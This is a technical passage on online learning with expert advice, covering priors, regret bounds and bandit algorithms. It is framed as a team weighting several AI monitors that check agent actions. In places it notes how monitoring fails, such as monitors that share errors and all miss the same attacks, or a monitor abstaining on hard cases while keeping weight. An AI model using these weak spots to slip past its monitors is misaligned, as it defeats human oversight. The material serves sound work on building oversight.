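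A family name also may not be a good guide to redundancy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same provider or architecture, but also between more accurate models with different providers and architectures. On one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question had a mean correlation of 0.83 across pairs, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

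Perhaps the team should measure overlap from its monitors' verdicts and give overlapping monitors less prior weight. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) studies weights that shrink smoothly as an item gains near-duplicates. Two of the principles it draws on suit a prior well: every item keeps a positive weight, and adding an item changes only the weights of items close to it. Adding a sixth version of A would then lower the weights of the other versions of A and leave D's weight unchanged.

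Errors that all candidates share leave regret unchanged, so a pool of monitors that all miss the same attacks can still have excellent regret bounds.

### The best possible trade-offs

Because the prior weights sum to 1, a prior that improves the exponential-weights regret bound for one candidate worsens it for another. This trade-off could in principle be a defect of the rule or of its proof. *The Pareto Regret Frontier* (Koolen, 2013) works out which trade-offs any rule can achieve for two candidates.

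He started with the tuning of η. If the team knew that candidate i would be best, it could choose η to suit that candidate's prior, and the bound would become √(½ · T · ln(1/πᵢ)). For the four monitors this gives 16, 26, 31 and 48 errors, each equal to or slightly below the figure in the first table. But A's bound requires η = 0.064 and D's requires η = 0.192, and the team has to pick one value, so the proof doesn't guarantee all four bounds at once.

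Koolen considers a game in which the two candidates disagree in every round and exactly one is right. He shows that the pairs of regrets achievable in this game are also achievable for any two candidates with losses between 0 and 1, and that no others are. With one action, a team that follows the first monitor with probability 0.7 has regret of at most 0.3 against it and 0.7 against the second, and no rule can make the two limits add up to less than 1. With two actions, the team can limit regret to ½ against each monitor by tossing a coin for the first action and then following whichever monitor was right. To guarantee zero regret against one monitor, a team must follow it every time, and the team's regret against the other can then reach T, the number of actions.

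For longer horizons, the Pareto frontier (the boundary of what is achievable) consists of straight segments between T + 1 corner points, for which Koolen gives an exact formula. Each new action adds a corner midway between every two neighbouring corners of the old frontier. Koolen also gives a simple strategy for achieving a corner. Each monitor has a target, lower for the one the team wants to stay closer to, and the two targets add up to the number of actions left. Before each action, the team tosses fair coins, counting heads for one monitor and tails for the other, and follows the monitor whose count reaches its target first. Once the true label is known, the team subtracts one from the target of the monitor that was right.

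Coin tosses also explain why the frontier lies where it does. Suppose a fair coin decides which monitor is right each time. Any rule then expects T/2 errors. Monitor X makes T/2 + S/2 errors and monitor Y makes T/2 − S/2, where S is the sum of T random steps of +1 or −1. If the team guarantees regret of at most r_X against X and r_Y against Y, its loss is at most the smaller of X's errors plus r_X and Y's errors plus r_Y. Averaging over the coin tosses and rearranging gives

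r_X + r_Y ≥ average of |r_X − r_Y + S|.

This rules out every pair that fails the inequality. Andoni and Panigrahy (2013), in *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs*, trace this kind of condition to work by Cover in 1965, which also shows that a rule exists for every pair that satisfies the inequality. When the two regrets are equal, the inequality becomes 2r ≥ average of |S|. That average is about √(2T/π), so the lowest possible r is about 0.399√T. For T = 1,000, that is 12.6 errors, compared with 18.6 from the standard bound for Hedge with two equally trusted candidates.

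For large T, Koolen's frontier is the set of pairs √T · f(u) and √T · f(−u), where u can be any number and

f(u) = u · erf(√2 · u) + exp(−2u²)/√(2π) + u.

Here erf is the error function from the normal distribution, and u sets how far the trade-off leans towards one candidate.

Koolen used the frontier to test guarantees of the form √(c · T · ln(1/q)), where q is a candidate's prior weight. He proves that, in the limit of long horizons, a rule can meet them for every division of the prior between two candidates exactly when c is at least 1. The proof for Hedge suggests c = ½, which is too small, but according to his formula it fails only when one candidate's prior weight is below roughly 1 in 30,000.

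Even with c = 1, the square-root form is looser than necessary. In the balanced case it allows regret of √(ln 2) · √T, or 0.833√T, although 0.399√T is achievable. For 1,000 actions, that is a regret of 26.3 errors instead of 12.6.

The waste is greater for a lopsided prior. Suppose an established monitor has 99 percent of the trust and a newcomer has 1 percent. The form allows regret of 3.2 errors against the established monitor and 67.9 against the newcomer. On the frontier, a team that accepts the same 3.2 against the established monitor can limit regret against the newcomer to about 31.7, less than half as much. If the team instead accepts 67.9 against the newcomer, it can reduce regret against the established monitor to about 0.2.

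That last trade-off resembles a promise that a new system will do no harm. *Optimizing the Preconditioner* uses a prior for a similar purpose, with "do nothing" as one of the experts, so that the learner is never much worse than that baseline. With exponential weights at η = 0.105, the bound on regret against the baseline stays at or above 13.2 however much weight the baseline gets, because the horizon term remains. Andoni and Panigrahy cite earlier work showing that regret against one expert can shrink towards zero as T grows, if the learner accepts regret of order √(T · log T) against the other. On Koolen's frontier, a team that accepts regret of 83 errors against the newcomer can limit regret against the established monitor to about 0.04. But the guarantee against the newcomer then helps only if the newcomer makes at least 83 fewer errors than the established monitor. A team that wants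 the guarantee to help with a more modest improvement has to accept regret above 0.04 against the established monitor.

Koolen left the exact frontier for more than two candidates open, but built rules for larger pools by combining two candidates into one, treating the result as a new candidate, and repeating. Arranging the candidates like a knockout tournament adds 0.399√T errors at each level. The total for four equally trusted monitors is 25 errors, slightly below Hedge's 26, but for sixteen it is 50 against Hedge's 37. A lopsided arrangement, which adds candidates one at a time in order of decreasing prior weight, keeps the logarithm under the square root for any prior, with a constant above 1. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (2015) studies the frontier for a learner who sees only the loss of the candidate it used.

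Koolen states, without giving the proof, that in certain log-loss games each optimal trade-off comes from one Bayesian mixture and each mixture gives an optimal trade-off. This is plausible in the simple case where each of the four monitors predicts a different sequence of labels with complete certainty. To keep its regret against monitor i to at most rᵢ, the team must give that monitor's sequence a probability of at least exp(−rᵢ). The probabilities of different sequences add up to at most 1, so the four values of exp(−rᵢ) do too, and the team can use them as prior weights. This correspondence does not hold for right-or-wrong errors, and Koolen concludes that for them "simply putting a prior is not the definitive answer".

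### Infinitely many candidates

A team can weight all candidates equally in a finite pool, but it has to favour some in an infinite pool, since infinitely many equal positive weights can't sum to 1. Hutter and Poland mention two natural examples of infinite pools, the polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on for predicting a series, and the set of all computable predictors. They describe each candidate by its complexity, k = ln(1/π), and the prior adds k/η to the bound. One workable prior gives the i-th candidate a complexity of ½ + 2 · ln i. The hundredth candidate then has k = 9.7 and the millionth has k = 28.1, so even a candidate far down the list need not add a very large penalty.

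Their rule, Follow the Perturbed Leader, adds a penalty of k/η to each candidate's past errors, subtracts a random amount and follows the candidate with the lowest result. If η falls as 1/√t, where t is the current round, regret against every candidate is at most (k + 2)√T for every horizon T. Because k is outside the square root, the bound is loose for very improbable candidates. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a bound with the same weakness for a version of Hedge that sets its own learning rate.

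Hutter and Poland arrange the candidates in two levels to bring k under the square root. They group candidates of similar complexity, run a perturbed leader in each group with a learning rate suited to that complexity, and use another perturbed leader to choose among the groups. Regret is then about 2√(2Tk) for large k, but choosing among the groups adds terms that dominate for ordinary priors. For D, with k = 4.6 and T = 1,000, the limit is 209 errors for the simple version and 400 for the two-level version. The two-level limit is lower only when k exceeds about 19, which corresponds to a prior weight of 1 in 200 million. The two-level version therefore suits huge classes of programs, while a team with four monitors and a known horizon gets a much better guarantee from plain exponential weights at a fixed η.

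Hutter and Poland also compare their bounds with those for a Bayesian who correctly assumes that one of the candidates generates the data. If the best predictor based on that candidate has expected loss L, the Bayesian's is at most L + 2√(Lk) + 2k. The bound for their two-level rule has the same leading form, √(Lk), with a somewhat larger constant. It holds for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1, whether or not any candidate is true.

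## Setting the learning rate and handling candidates that change

The learning rate of 0.105 suits a team that expects 1,000 actions and trusts its four monitors equally. For a single candidate i, the bound ln(1/πᵢ)/η + ηT/8 is lowest at η = √(8 · ln(1/πᵢ) / T). To use this formula, the team has to know the number of actions T and which candidate will prove best. It also helps to know how often that candidate will err. Seldin's version of the bound grows with the candidate's errors instead of the number of rounds, and the best η under it for candidate D is about 0.38 if D makes 40 errors and 0.14 if it makes 400.

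The next table shows the effect of η in two cases. The first is the team's record over the 1,000 actions, with ranges covering every possible order of the errors. The second is the alternating sequence that defeats follow-the-leader, with two equally trusted monitors.

| η | Expected errors on the team's record | Regret when errors alternate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 76.6 to 77.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.105 | 68.5 to 72.2 | 13.4 |
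| 0.5 | 49.2 to 62.5 | 62.4 |
| 2 | 42.3 to 97.8 | 231 |

At η = 0.01 the team hardly learns. D has only 1.4 percent of the weight after 1,000 actions, and the team would have done about as well by always drawing from its prior. At η = 2 each error divides a monitor's weight by 7.4. This may bring the team close to D's 40 errors, but a short run of unlucky errors can also shift most of the weight.

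The doubling trick is a simple way to handle an unknown horizon. The team guesses a short horizon, tunes η for it, and restarts with a horizon twice as long whenever the current one ends. The bounds for the separate blocks add up to at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known horizon. Each restart also discards everything the team has learned about its monitors.

### AdaHedge

AdaHedge, an algorithm by de Rooij and colleagues, lowers η gradually instead, by an amount that depends on the losses so far. It tracks the mixability gaps between the chooser's loss and ln(Wₜ₋₁/Wₜ)/η. With K equally trusted candidates, the usual tuning balances the prior term, ln K/η, against the worst-case sum of these gaps, ηT/8. AdaHedge uses the actual sum, Δ, which the team can calculate after every round:

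ηₜ = ln K / Δₜ₋₁.

Since Δ starts at zero, η starts at infinity. Suppose the four monitors have equal weights and only A errs on the first action. The expected loss and the gap are both 0.25, so η is ln 4 / 0.25, or 5.5, for the second action. A's share drops from 25 percent to 0.1 percent. If only B errs on the second action, Δ rises to 0.51 and η falls to 2.7. The team then recomputes every weight from the start with the new η, which brings A back up to 3 percent. The team has to store each monitor's error total because multiplying the old weights by a new factor would give a different result.

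The regret of AdaHedge is at most 2Δ, and de Rooij and colleagues turn this into a bound that depends only on the loss L of the best candidate:

regret ≤ 2 · √(L · (T − L)/T · ln K) + (16/3) · ln K + 2.

With four equally trusted monitors, T = 1,000 and L = 40, AdaHedge's limit is 24 errors. The Hoeffding bound gives a limit of 26 for Hedge with η tuned to the known horizon. If the best monitor errs half the time, AdaHedge's limit rises to 47, while Hedge's stays at 26. In the worst case, then, not knowing the horizon multiplies the main term by √2 and adds about 9 errors.

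De Rooij and colleagues start from equal weights, but their argument also works with unequal prior weights. If the team keeps the rule η = ln 4/Δ, regret against candidate i is at most (1 + ln(1/πᵢ)/ln 4) · Δ, which is 1.4Δ for A and 4.3Δ for D. This bound grows linearly with ln(1/πᵢ) rather than with its square root, so a candidate with a very low prior weight has a larger regret bound than it would if η were chosen for that candidate.

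AdaHedge can also become too cautious. A few hard rounds early on increase Δ and lower η, spreading the weight more evenly. Even weights lead to larger gaps, which lower η again. De Rooij and colleagues give a sequence in which one of two candidates errs on the first two actions and the errors alternate from then on. The other candidate leads throughout, so follow-the-leader has regret of at most 1, but AdaHedge's regret comes close to its worst-case bound. Their FlipFlop algorithm alternates between follow-the-leader and AdaHedge, switching whenever the gaps from one become too large relative to the gaps from the other. Its regret stays within a constant factor of follow-the-leader's, and it keeps AdaHedge's guarantee up to another constant. Running Hedge on top of the two rules would not achieve this, because combining them that way could add far more regret than either rule has alone.

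### AdaNormalHedge and Squint

AdaNormalHedge, the algorithm by Luo and Schapire that needs no learning rate, takes a prior directly. In each round the team subtracts a candidate's loss from its own expected loss. For candidate i, Rᵢ is the running total of these differences and Cᵢ is the total of their absolute values. The weight of i in the next round is proportional to

πᵢ · [Φ(Rᵢ + 1, Cᵢ + 1) − Φ(Rᵢ − 1, Cᵢ + 1)], where Φ(R, C) = exp(max(R, 0)² / (3C)).

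A candidate that has made at least one error more than the team gets no weight, but it regains some if the team later falls behind it. Regret against i is at most

√(3Cᵢ · (ln(1/πᵢ) + ln B + ln(1 + ln N))),

where N is the number of candidates and B grows only like ln T. For 1,000 actions and four monitors, the last two terms add 3.4 to the prior term, which is 4.6 for D. The prior stays inside the square root for every candidate at once, which no single η can achieve in the basic bound. In exchange, the formula has a constant of 3 where an ideally tuned Hedge has ½. Luo and Schapire contrast this with Adapt-ML-Prod, an earlier adaptive method whose bound includes a factor of ln N under any prior, so that a good prior gains it nothing.

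Squint, from Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*, treats η as one more unknown and puts a prior on it. For each candidate the team keeps Rᵢ and also Vᵢ, the sum of the squared differences. The version that Koolen and van Erven favour sets the weight of i proportional to

πᵢ · ∫ exp(η · Rᵢ − η² · Vᵢ) dη, with η running from 0 to ½.

The integral has a closed form, so each round takes about as much work as Hedge. The proof follows an average of exp(η · R − η² · V) − 1 over all candidates and learning rates. The average starts at zero, and Squint chooses its weights so that it never rises. If the prior on η sat exactly on the best value, R/(2V), this would give πᵢ · exp(Rᵢ² / (4Vᵢ)) ≤ 1, and so

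Rᵢ ≤ 2 · √(Vᵢ · ln(1/πᵢ)).

Because nobody knows the best learning rate η, the prior has to cover a range of values, and this adds a term to ln(1/πᵢ). A uniform prior on η adds about ln V. A prior that puts more mass on small learning rates reduces this to ln ln V, but Koolen and van Erven have no efficient way to compute the resulting weights. The version above, whose prior has density 1/η, adds ln ln T. That density has an infinite integral, but the weights are still well defined.

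Vᵢ stops growing once nearly all the weight is on candidate i, because the team's loss then nearly equals that candidate's. Squint's regret therefore levels off when one monitor is clearly best.

The next table compares the guarantees for the team's prior. All the figures reflect how few errors the monitors make, and none depends on the weights settling on one monitor. The last column keeps D's error rate at 4 percent and the fixed η at 0.105.

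| Rule | Limit against A, 1,000 actions | Limit against D, 1,000 actions | Limit against D, 1 million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, η = 0.105 | 10 | 48 | 2,270 |
| AdaHedge started from the prior | 19 | 59 | 1,040 |
| AdaNormalHedge | 55 | 68 | 1,460 |
| Squint | 89 | 132 | 1,990 |

For a run of 1,000 actions, a sensible fixed η has the best guarantees, and a team that knows roughly how many actions to expect has little reason to use anything more elaborate. For a run of a million actions, that same η is too high, and all three adaptive rules do better without retuning.

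### Recent work on adaptive rates

Research from 2026 has improved the theory more than the guarantees for short deployments. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* gives a rule with no learning rate whose bound depends on the variance of the losses and on the fraction of candidates that do well. The paper also describes a 2021 proof by Marinov and Zimmert that the ideal bound of this kind is impossible when the variance is taken under the chooser's own weights. The new rule measures variance under different weights, and its bound includes a start-up term. With four monitors, the bound allows at least 244 more errors than the best monitor makes, even if the monitors never differ.

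*Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (Balsubramani, 2026) adds a term for changes in η to its exact equation for regret, and recommends an η that falls with the square root of the difficulty observed so far. In a simulation with eight candidates and 2,000 rounds, this schedule had regret of 7.84 and another adaptive schedule had 7.99. A fixed η of 0.43 had slightly lower regret, at 7.80, but the adaptive schedules did not need anyone to find that value.

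Unbounded losses add more unknowns. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) studies losses that are occasionally very large. An algorithm given two numbers that describe the tail achieves the best possible rates on both adversarial and random data. The paper also has two adaptive algorithms. One has a suboptimal bound when a single expert is clearly best, and the other loses a factor of log T.

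### When the best candidate changes

So far the team's benchmark has been a single monitor or a fixed mixture. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) argues that such a benchmark is often too coarse when the best expert drifts, changes abruptly or alternates among specialists. The natural benchmark is then a sequence of monitors, such as "A for the first 500 actions, then C".

Plain Hedge is slow to follow such a sequence because it counts old errors as heavily as recent ones. Suppose that C errs on 10 percent of actions and D on 4 percent for 10,000 actions, so that C makes 600 more errors than D. If its vendor then retrains C so that it errs on only 1 percent, C needs about 19,000 further actions to match D's weight at η = 0.105. Lowering η over time lengthens such delays, and Balsubramani notes that a schedule of this kind is late to track a change of leader.

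Fixed share, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998, prevents weights from falling so far. After each Hedge update, the team takes a small fraction α of the total weight and hands it back to all the candidates. If it does so in proportion to the prior, the rule is

new share of i = (1 − α) · (share of i after the Hedge update) + α · πᵢ.

With α = 0.001, C's share never falls below 0.00014, and after retraining it catches up with D within about 2,800 actions.

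The cost follows from a second way of reading the rule, which *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* uses. Fixed share gives the same result as Hedge run over every possible sequence of candidates. With four monitors and 1,000 actions there are 4 to the power of 1,000 sequences, but the calculation needs only four weights. The prior on sequences picks the first candidate from π. In each later round it keeps the current candidate with probability 1 − α, and with probability α it draws again from π. A sequence with k switches therefore adds at most this amount to the chooser's loss:

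(1/η) · [ln(1/π of the first candidate) + Σ over switches of (ln(1/α) + ln(1/π of the new candidate)) + (T − 1 − k) · ln(1/(1 − α))].

Under log loss, or squared error with averaged outputs, this is the whole regret bound. A team that draws a monitor adds ηT/8.

With α = 0.001, a switch to C adds 8.9/η to the bound, and the rounds without a switch add about 1/η in total over 1,000 actions. These terms are small under log loss, where η = 1. For right-or-wrong errors at η = 0.105, the switch alone adds 84 errors. Even with the best η for a sequence that starts with A and switches once to C, the whole bound is 72 errors. Over 1,000 actions, the guarantee is therefore useful only if the switch avoids more than 72 errors, though it can be valuable over hundreds of thousands of actions.

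The fraction α also needs tuning, since its best value is roughly the number of switches divided by T. Setting α = 1/t in round t avoids this tuning. According to *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, a switch in round t then adds ln t to the regret bound instead of ln(1/α), and the rounds without a switch add at most ln T in total. For right-or-wrong errors, however, the choice of η still depends on the number of switches. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) gives the best possible worst-case regret against S switches among N experts as of order √(T · S · ln N). Without tuning, the best bound Luo and Schapire can derive for fixed share grows in proportion to the number of stretches between switches, instead of its square root.

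Their solution starts a fresh copy of every monitor in every round. Each copy counts only the errors since its start, so some copy always has a record that begins just after the latest change. With four monitors, there are 4,000 copies by round 1,000. A scheme that needs less computation runs copies of the whole learning algorithm on intervals whose lengths are powers of two, and uses a second algorithm to choose among the copies. Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, explains that only 10 copies are then active at round 1,000. He adds that the standard way of combining them loses Squint's advantages on easy data, and he modifies the method to preserve those advantages. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) likewise keeps a number of copies that grows only with log T, and its guarantee holds without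 advance knowledge of how many switches occur or when.

### A new monitor after 500 actions

A team that knows when a new candidate appears can do better than fixed share, because it has to give out weight only once. Suppose monitor E becomes available after action 500. The older monitors make half their errors in each half of the deployment, so in the second half A makes 40 errors, B 30, C 50 and D 20, while E makes 5. At η = 0.105, B has 49 percent of the weight when E arrives, A 42 percent, D 6 percent and C 3 percent.

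If the team stores unscaled weights, it could easily give E too large a share. The four monitors' weights now add up to only 0.022. Entering E with a weight of 0.01, in the belief that this means 1 percent, would give it a share of 32 percent, as if it had a perfect record on the actions it never saw. By action 1,000, the same entry would give a newcomer 93 percent.

The GrowingHedge algorithm in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* credits a newcomer with the team's own record instead. E enters with weight π_E · exp(−η · the team's loss so far). The value π_E can be any positive number, and the team can choose it on the day E arrives. The prior weights no longer have to sum to 1. Under an exp-concave loss, regret against E from its arrival onwards is at most

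(1/η) · ln(sum of all prior weights so far / π_E).

With π_E = 1/9 and an older total of 1, this is ln(10)/η. A nearly identical rule sets E's share to 10 percent and multiplies every other share by 0.9. This rule also works for a team that draws a monitor. With these shares as the prior, the basic bound applies from action 501 and limits regret against E over the last 500 actions to ln(10)/η + 500η/8, or about 28 errors.

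The next table gives the expected errors in the second half for several starting shares, including the case where E turns out to be bad.

| Starting share of E | Team's errors if E makes 5 | Team's errors if E makes 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 to 33.8 | 32.1 to 33.8 |
| 1% | 30.6 to 32.3 | 32.2 to 33.9 |
| 10% | 22.9 to 24.1 | 33.1 to 34.8 |
| 50% | 11.1 to 11.7 | 38.7 to 40.7 |

Giving the new monitor, E, a starting share of 10 percent prevents about nine errors if E is good and adds about one if E is bad. At that share, E overtakes B as the monitor with the most weight about 284 actions after it arrives, if errors are evenly spaced. At 1 percent, E hardly helps before the deployment ends.

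If new versions keep arriving, equal prior weights add ln(number of monitors so far)/η to the regret bound against any one of them. The team can instead give each arrival a smaller prior weight than the last, which tightens the bound for earlier monitors but loosens it for later ones. A known update to an existing monitor can also be added as a new candidate, and the old version dropped if it is no longer available. If a vendor changes a model without notice, the team doesn't know when to add a new candidate, so fixed share is safer.

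### Candidates that answer only some queries

Some monitors cover only part of the work, such as one that checks code but gives no verdict on web browsing. Scoring its missing verdicts as correct would make it look better than it is, and scoring them as errors would exclude a monitor that is useful for code.

For averaged outputs, *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* describes the abstention trick, which treats an absent candidate as if it had given the team's own answer. The team averages the outputs of the candidates that answered, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. Absent candidates are assigned the loss of that average, so the team's regret against them is zero in that round. Under an exp-concave loss, the team's regret against candidate i over the rounds it answered is at most ln(1/πᵢ)/η.

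A team that draws a monitor can leave the shares of absent monitors unchanged and apply the Hedge update to the rest, keeping their combined share the same. Suppose D checks only code, the next action is a web search, and only A errs on it. The team draws from A, B and C, whose shares add up to 0.99. The update lowers A's share from 0.60 to 0.575, moves the difference to B and C, and leaves D's share at 0.01. If D answers 300 of the 1,000 actions, the horizon term includes only those 300, and regret against D over them is at most about 48 errors.

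Luo and Schapire extend this to candidates that report a confidence between 0 and 1 for each query. AdaNormalHedge multiplies both a candidate's weight and its regret for the round by its confidence. A monitor that has not yet arrived counts as having zero confidence, so the same algorithm handles newcomers even when their number isn't known in advance.

These rules score a candidate only on the queries it answers, so a monitor that abstains on every hard case can still keep a large share of the weight. If the team needs coverage as well as accuracy, it should count an unjustified abstention as a loss.

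## What a poor prior costs when only the chosen candidate is scored

The figures so far assume full feedback. Now suppose that A, B, C and D are models that write code, and that a reviewer scores only the code the team uses, so the team gets bandit feedback. As in the earlier record, the error rates are 8 percent for A, 6 percent for B, 10 percent for C and 4 percent for D.

The simplest rule is to use whichever model has the lowest estimated error rate. Suppose the team starts by guessing 7 percent for A, 10 percent for B, 12 percent for C and 15 percent for D. It uses A, and its estimate for A settles near 8 percent. The other three guesses never change because only A is scored, so the team keeps using A. Over 1,000 tasks, A makes about 40 more errors than D would have made, and over 10,000 tasks, about 400 more.

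A guess that is too generous does less damage than one that is too harsh, because a harsh guess keeps the team from using the candidate and seeing the evidence that would correct the guess. If the team had guessed 2 percent for C, it would have used C, seen the errors and switched to another candidate.

### Estimating losses the team did not see

Hedge requires a loss for every candidate. If the team instead updates only the weight of the model it used, a model's weight falls faster the more often the team uses it. The models' shares of the total weight settle where error rate times share is the same for all four. D ends up with about 39 percent of the weight, and the team's error rate stays near 6.2 percent however long it continues.

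EXP3, the standard bandit version of exponential weights, corrects for how often the team uses each model. It starts from the prior and runs Hedge on estimated losses. In each round the team

1. draws one model with the current shares as probabilities, uses it and sees its loss;
2. divides that loss by the model's share to get its estimated loss, and sets the estimated loss of every other model to 0;
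3. applies the Hedge update to the estimated losses.

Dividing by the share makes the estimates right on average. A model with share p and loss ℓ gets the estimate ℓ/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages to ℓ. A single estimate can still be far off. If the team draws D while its share is 1 percent and D errs, the estimated loss is 100. With η = 0.1, D's weight shrinks by a factor of about 22,000, and its share falls to roughly 1 in 2 million. D regains its earlier weight relative to A only once A's estimated losses have also grown by 100, which takes about 1,250 tasks.

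The inequality that Seldin uses for candidates that rarely err also gives a bound for EXP3. Its second term contains p × (estimated loss)² for each model, which averages to ℓ². With K candidates, the expected regret against candidate i is therefore at most

ln(1/πᵢ)/η + ηKT/2.

An appendix to *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* states this bound with a second term twice as large. With four equally trusted models, 1,000 tasks and the best η (0.026), the limit is 105 errors, four times Hedge's 26. With the team's prior and the same η, the limit is 72 if A is best and 228 if D is best.

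These limits are too high to be useful over 1,000 tasks, since a team that used A throughout would have a regret of only 40. For right-or-wrong losses, KT can be replaced by the total number of errors the four models would have made between them, which is 280 here. With the ideal η for D, the limit then falls to 51, which is still above 40. Over 10,000 tasks, the same calculation gives a limit of 161, which is below the regret of 400 from using A throughout.

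EXP4 extends the method to candidates that advise on a choice. Suppose the four candidates are rules that each recommend one of two models, X or Y, for every task. On the next task, A and B recommend X, while C and D recommend Y. With the team's prior, EXP4 draws X with probability 0.85 and Y with probability 0.15. If it draws Y and Y fails, the estimated loss is 1/0.15, or 6.7, and EXP4 adds this to the recorded losses of both C and D. The team therefore tests D's advice on 15 percent of such tasks, although D has only 1 percent of the prior weight. K in the bound is now the number of models, two, however many rules give advice. A distrusted rule is hard to evaluate only when no trusted rule makes the same recommendation.

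### The price of favouring one candidate

As with Hedge, the second term of the EXP3 bound applies to the favourite too. Lowering η shrinks that term but raises the regret limit against every other candidate.

Tor Lattimore proves in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that no other rule can avoid this cost. He studies candidates whose rewards have fixed averages plus random noise, and gives each candidate i its own regret limit Bᵢ. Up to constant factors, a rule can meet all the limits exactly when

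Bᵢ ≥ Σ T/Bⱼ, summed over every other candidate j,

for each i whose limit is below T. With two candidates, the two limits must multiply to at least T. The next table applies this to an established model X and a newcomer Y over 10,000 tasks. The full-feedback column uses the square-root form that Koolen tested, and the bandit column leaves out constants.

| Regret limit against X | Limit against Y, full feedback | Limit against Y, bandit feedback |
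|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 100 |
| 30 | 157 | 333 |
| 10 | 215 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 265 | 3,333 |

Lowering the limit against X from 30 to 3 raises the limit against Y by about 70 percent with full feedback, but tenfold with bandit feedback.

The proof compares two situations that the team can tell apart only by using Y, the candidate it distrusts. Suppose X succeeds on half of all tasks, and the team limits its regret against X to 3 errors. In one situation, Y succeeds 3.7 percentage points less often than X. Each use of Y then adds 0.037 errors on average, so the team can use Y about 81 times before it reaches the limit. In the other, Y succeeds 3.7 points more often, and the team should always use it.

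But 81 results give little evidence about a difference this small. Pinsker's inequality, a standard limit on how well data can separate two hypotheses, implies that the probability of any event differs between the two situations by at most 0.67. So when Y is better, the team uses Y on at most about 68 percent of the 10,000 tasks, and its regret against Y is at least 120.

That is far below the 3,333 in the table, which shows how the limits scale and doesn't forecast errors. Lattimore's algorithm guarantees regret only within 252 times these limits. The difference from full feedback is clearer over longer runs. The team can tolerate at most 81 uses of a worse Y however long the deployment lasts, so the minimum regret grows in proportion to T. Over a million tasks, that minimum is about 12,300 errors, whereas the square-root form for full feedback allows about 3,400.

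With more candidates, favouring one raises the regret limits against the others further, because each candidate needs its own trial uses. If the team treats all four models alike over 10,000 tasks, the formula limits its regret against each to 173. If it limits its regret against A to 50, the limits against the other three can be 600 each, or 367, 733 and 1,100 if it also ranks them. Lattimore observes that the smallest limit and the order of the candidates determine all the other limits, up to a factor of about ln K.

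His algorithm scores each candidate by its average reward so far, plus a bonus for having few trials, minus a handicap of Bᵢ/T, which is the candidate's limit divided by the number of tasks. It then uses the candidate with the highest score. A low limit therefore gives the favourite a small handicap. A newcomer with a limit of 3,333 over 10,000 tasks has a handicap of 33 percentage points, and its bonus runs out after nine uses. In a simulation with ten candidates, this algorithm beat its evenly tuned counterpart when either of the two most favoured candidates was best, and did worse when any of the other eight was best.

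A similar trade-off appears in *causal bandits*, problems where the learner also sees variables that may explain the effect of its actions. *Causal Bandits* (2024) finds that the product of worst-case regret and regret when those variables are as informative as hoped must be at least the number of actions times T, up to logarithmic factors.

### Thompson sampling and a wrong prior

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses Bayes' theorem to decide how often to try each candidate. The team lists hypotheses about the candidates' success rates and gives each a prior probability. Before each task, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and uses the candidate that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It then uses the result to update the probabilities.

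*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) shows how much a poor prior increases the regret of Thompson sampling. If the prior gives the true hypothesis probability p, the worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is large. The upper bounds cover two candidates and two hypotheses, and assume that no single result can change the probabilities too much.

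The hard case for a small p is again a newcomer, Y, next to an established model, X. Under both hypotheses, X succeeds on half of all tasks. Y succeeds on 53.5 percent under the first hypothesis and 46.5 percent under the second. The first is true, but the team gives it a probability of only 1 percent, so at first the team uses Y on about one task in 100. The team learns nothing about which hypothesis is true from using X, since both predict the same results for X.

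Each use of Y raises the odds on the true hypothesis by about 1 percent on average, so the team needs about 460 uses to reach even odds. With full feedback, that takes about 460 tasks. With bandit feedback, if the odds rose steadily at this rate, it would take about 10,200 tasks, more than a deployment of 10,000 tasks would include. Using X throughout that deployment would cause 354 errors.

For T = 10,000 and a prior of 1 percent on the newcomer, the formulas give regret of order 1,000 if the newcomer is better and 10 if it is worse. The product of the two is 10,000, which equals T, as on Lattimore's frontier. Liu and Li conjecture that no algorithm does better for any p. They also find that the regret of EXP4, with the prior as its starting weights and a suitable learning rate, depends on p in the same way up to logarithmic factors. With EXP4, the team can choose the learning rate separately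 from the prior. Thompson sampling has no such setting, so a confident prior also means little exploration.

Bad luck can turn a reasonable prior into a poor one. The key fact in Liu and Li's proof is that the average of one divided by the current probability of the true hypothesis never changes. The chance that this probability ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is therefore at most one in ten. When it does fall, the team uses the better candidate less and so recovers slowly.

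These results assume that the hypotheses have no useful structure. If a team gives each model a separate, wide prior over possible error rates, it puts very little probability on the exact true rates. Thompson sampling still has good regret bounds in that setting because nearby hypotheses lead to the same choices. A prior is dangerous when it is confident about which model is best.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much reward Thompson sampling loses when it runs on a wrong prior instead of the true one, averaged over situations drawn from the true prior. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss over T rounds is at most 2T²ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the two priors. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give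 to any event.

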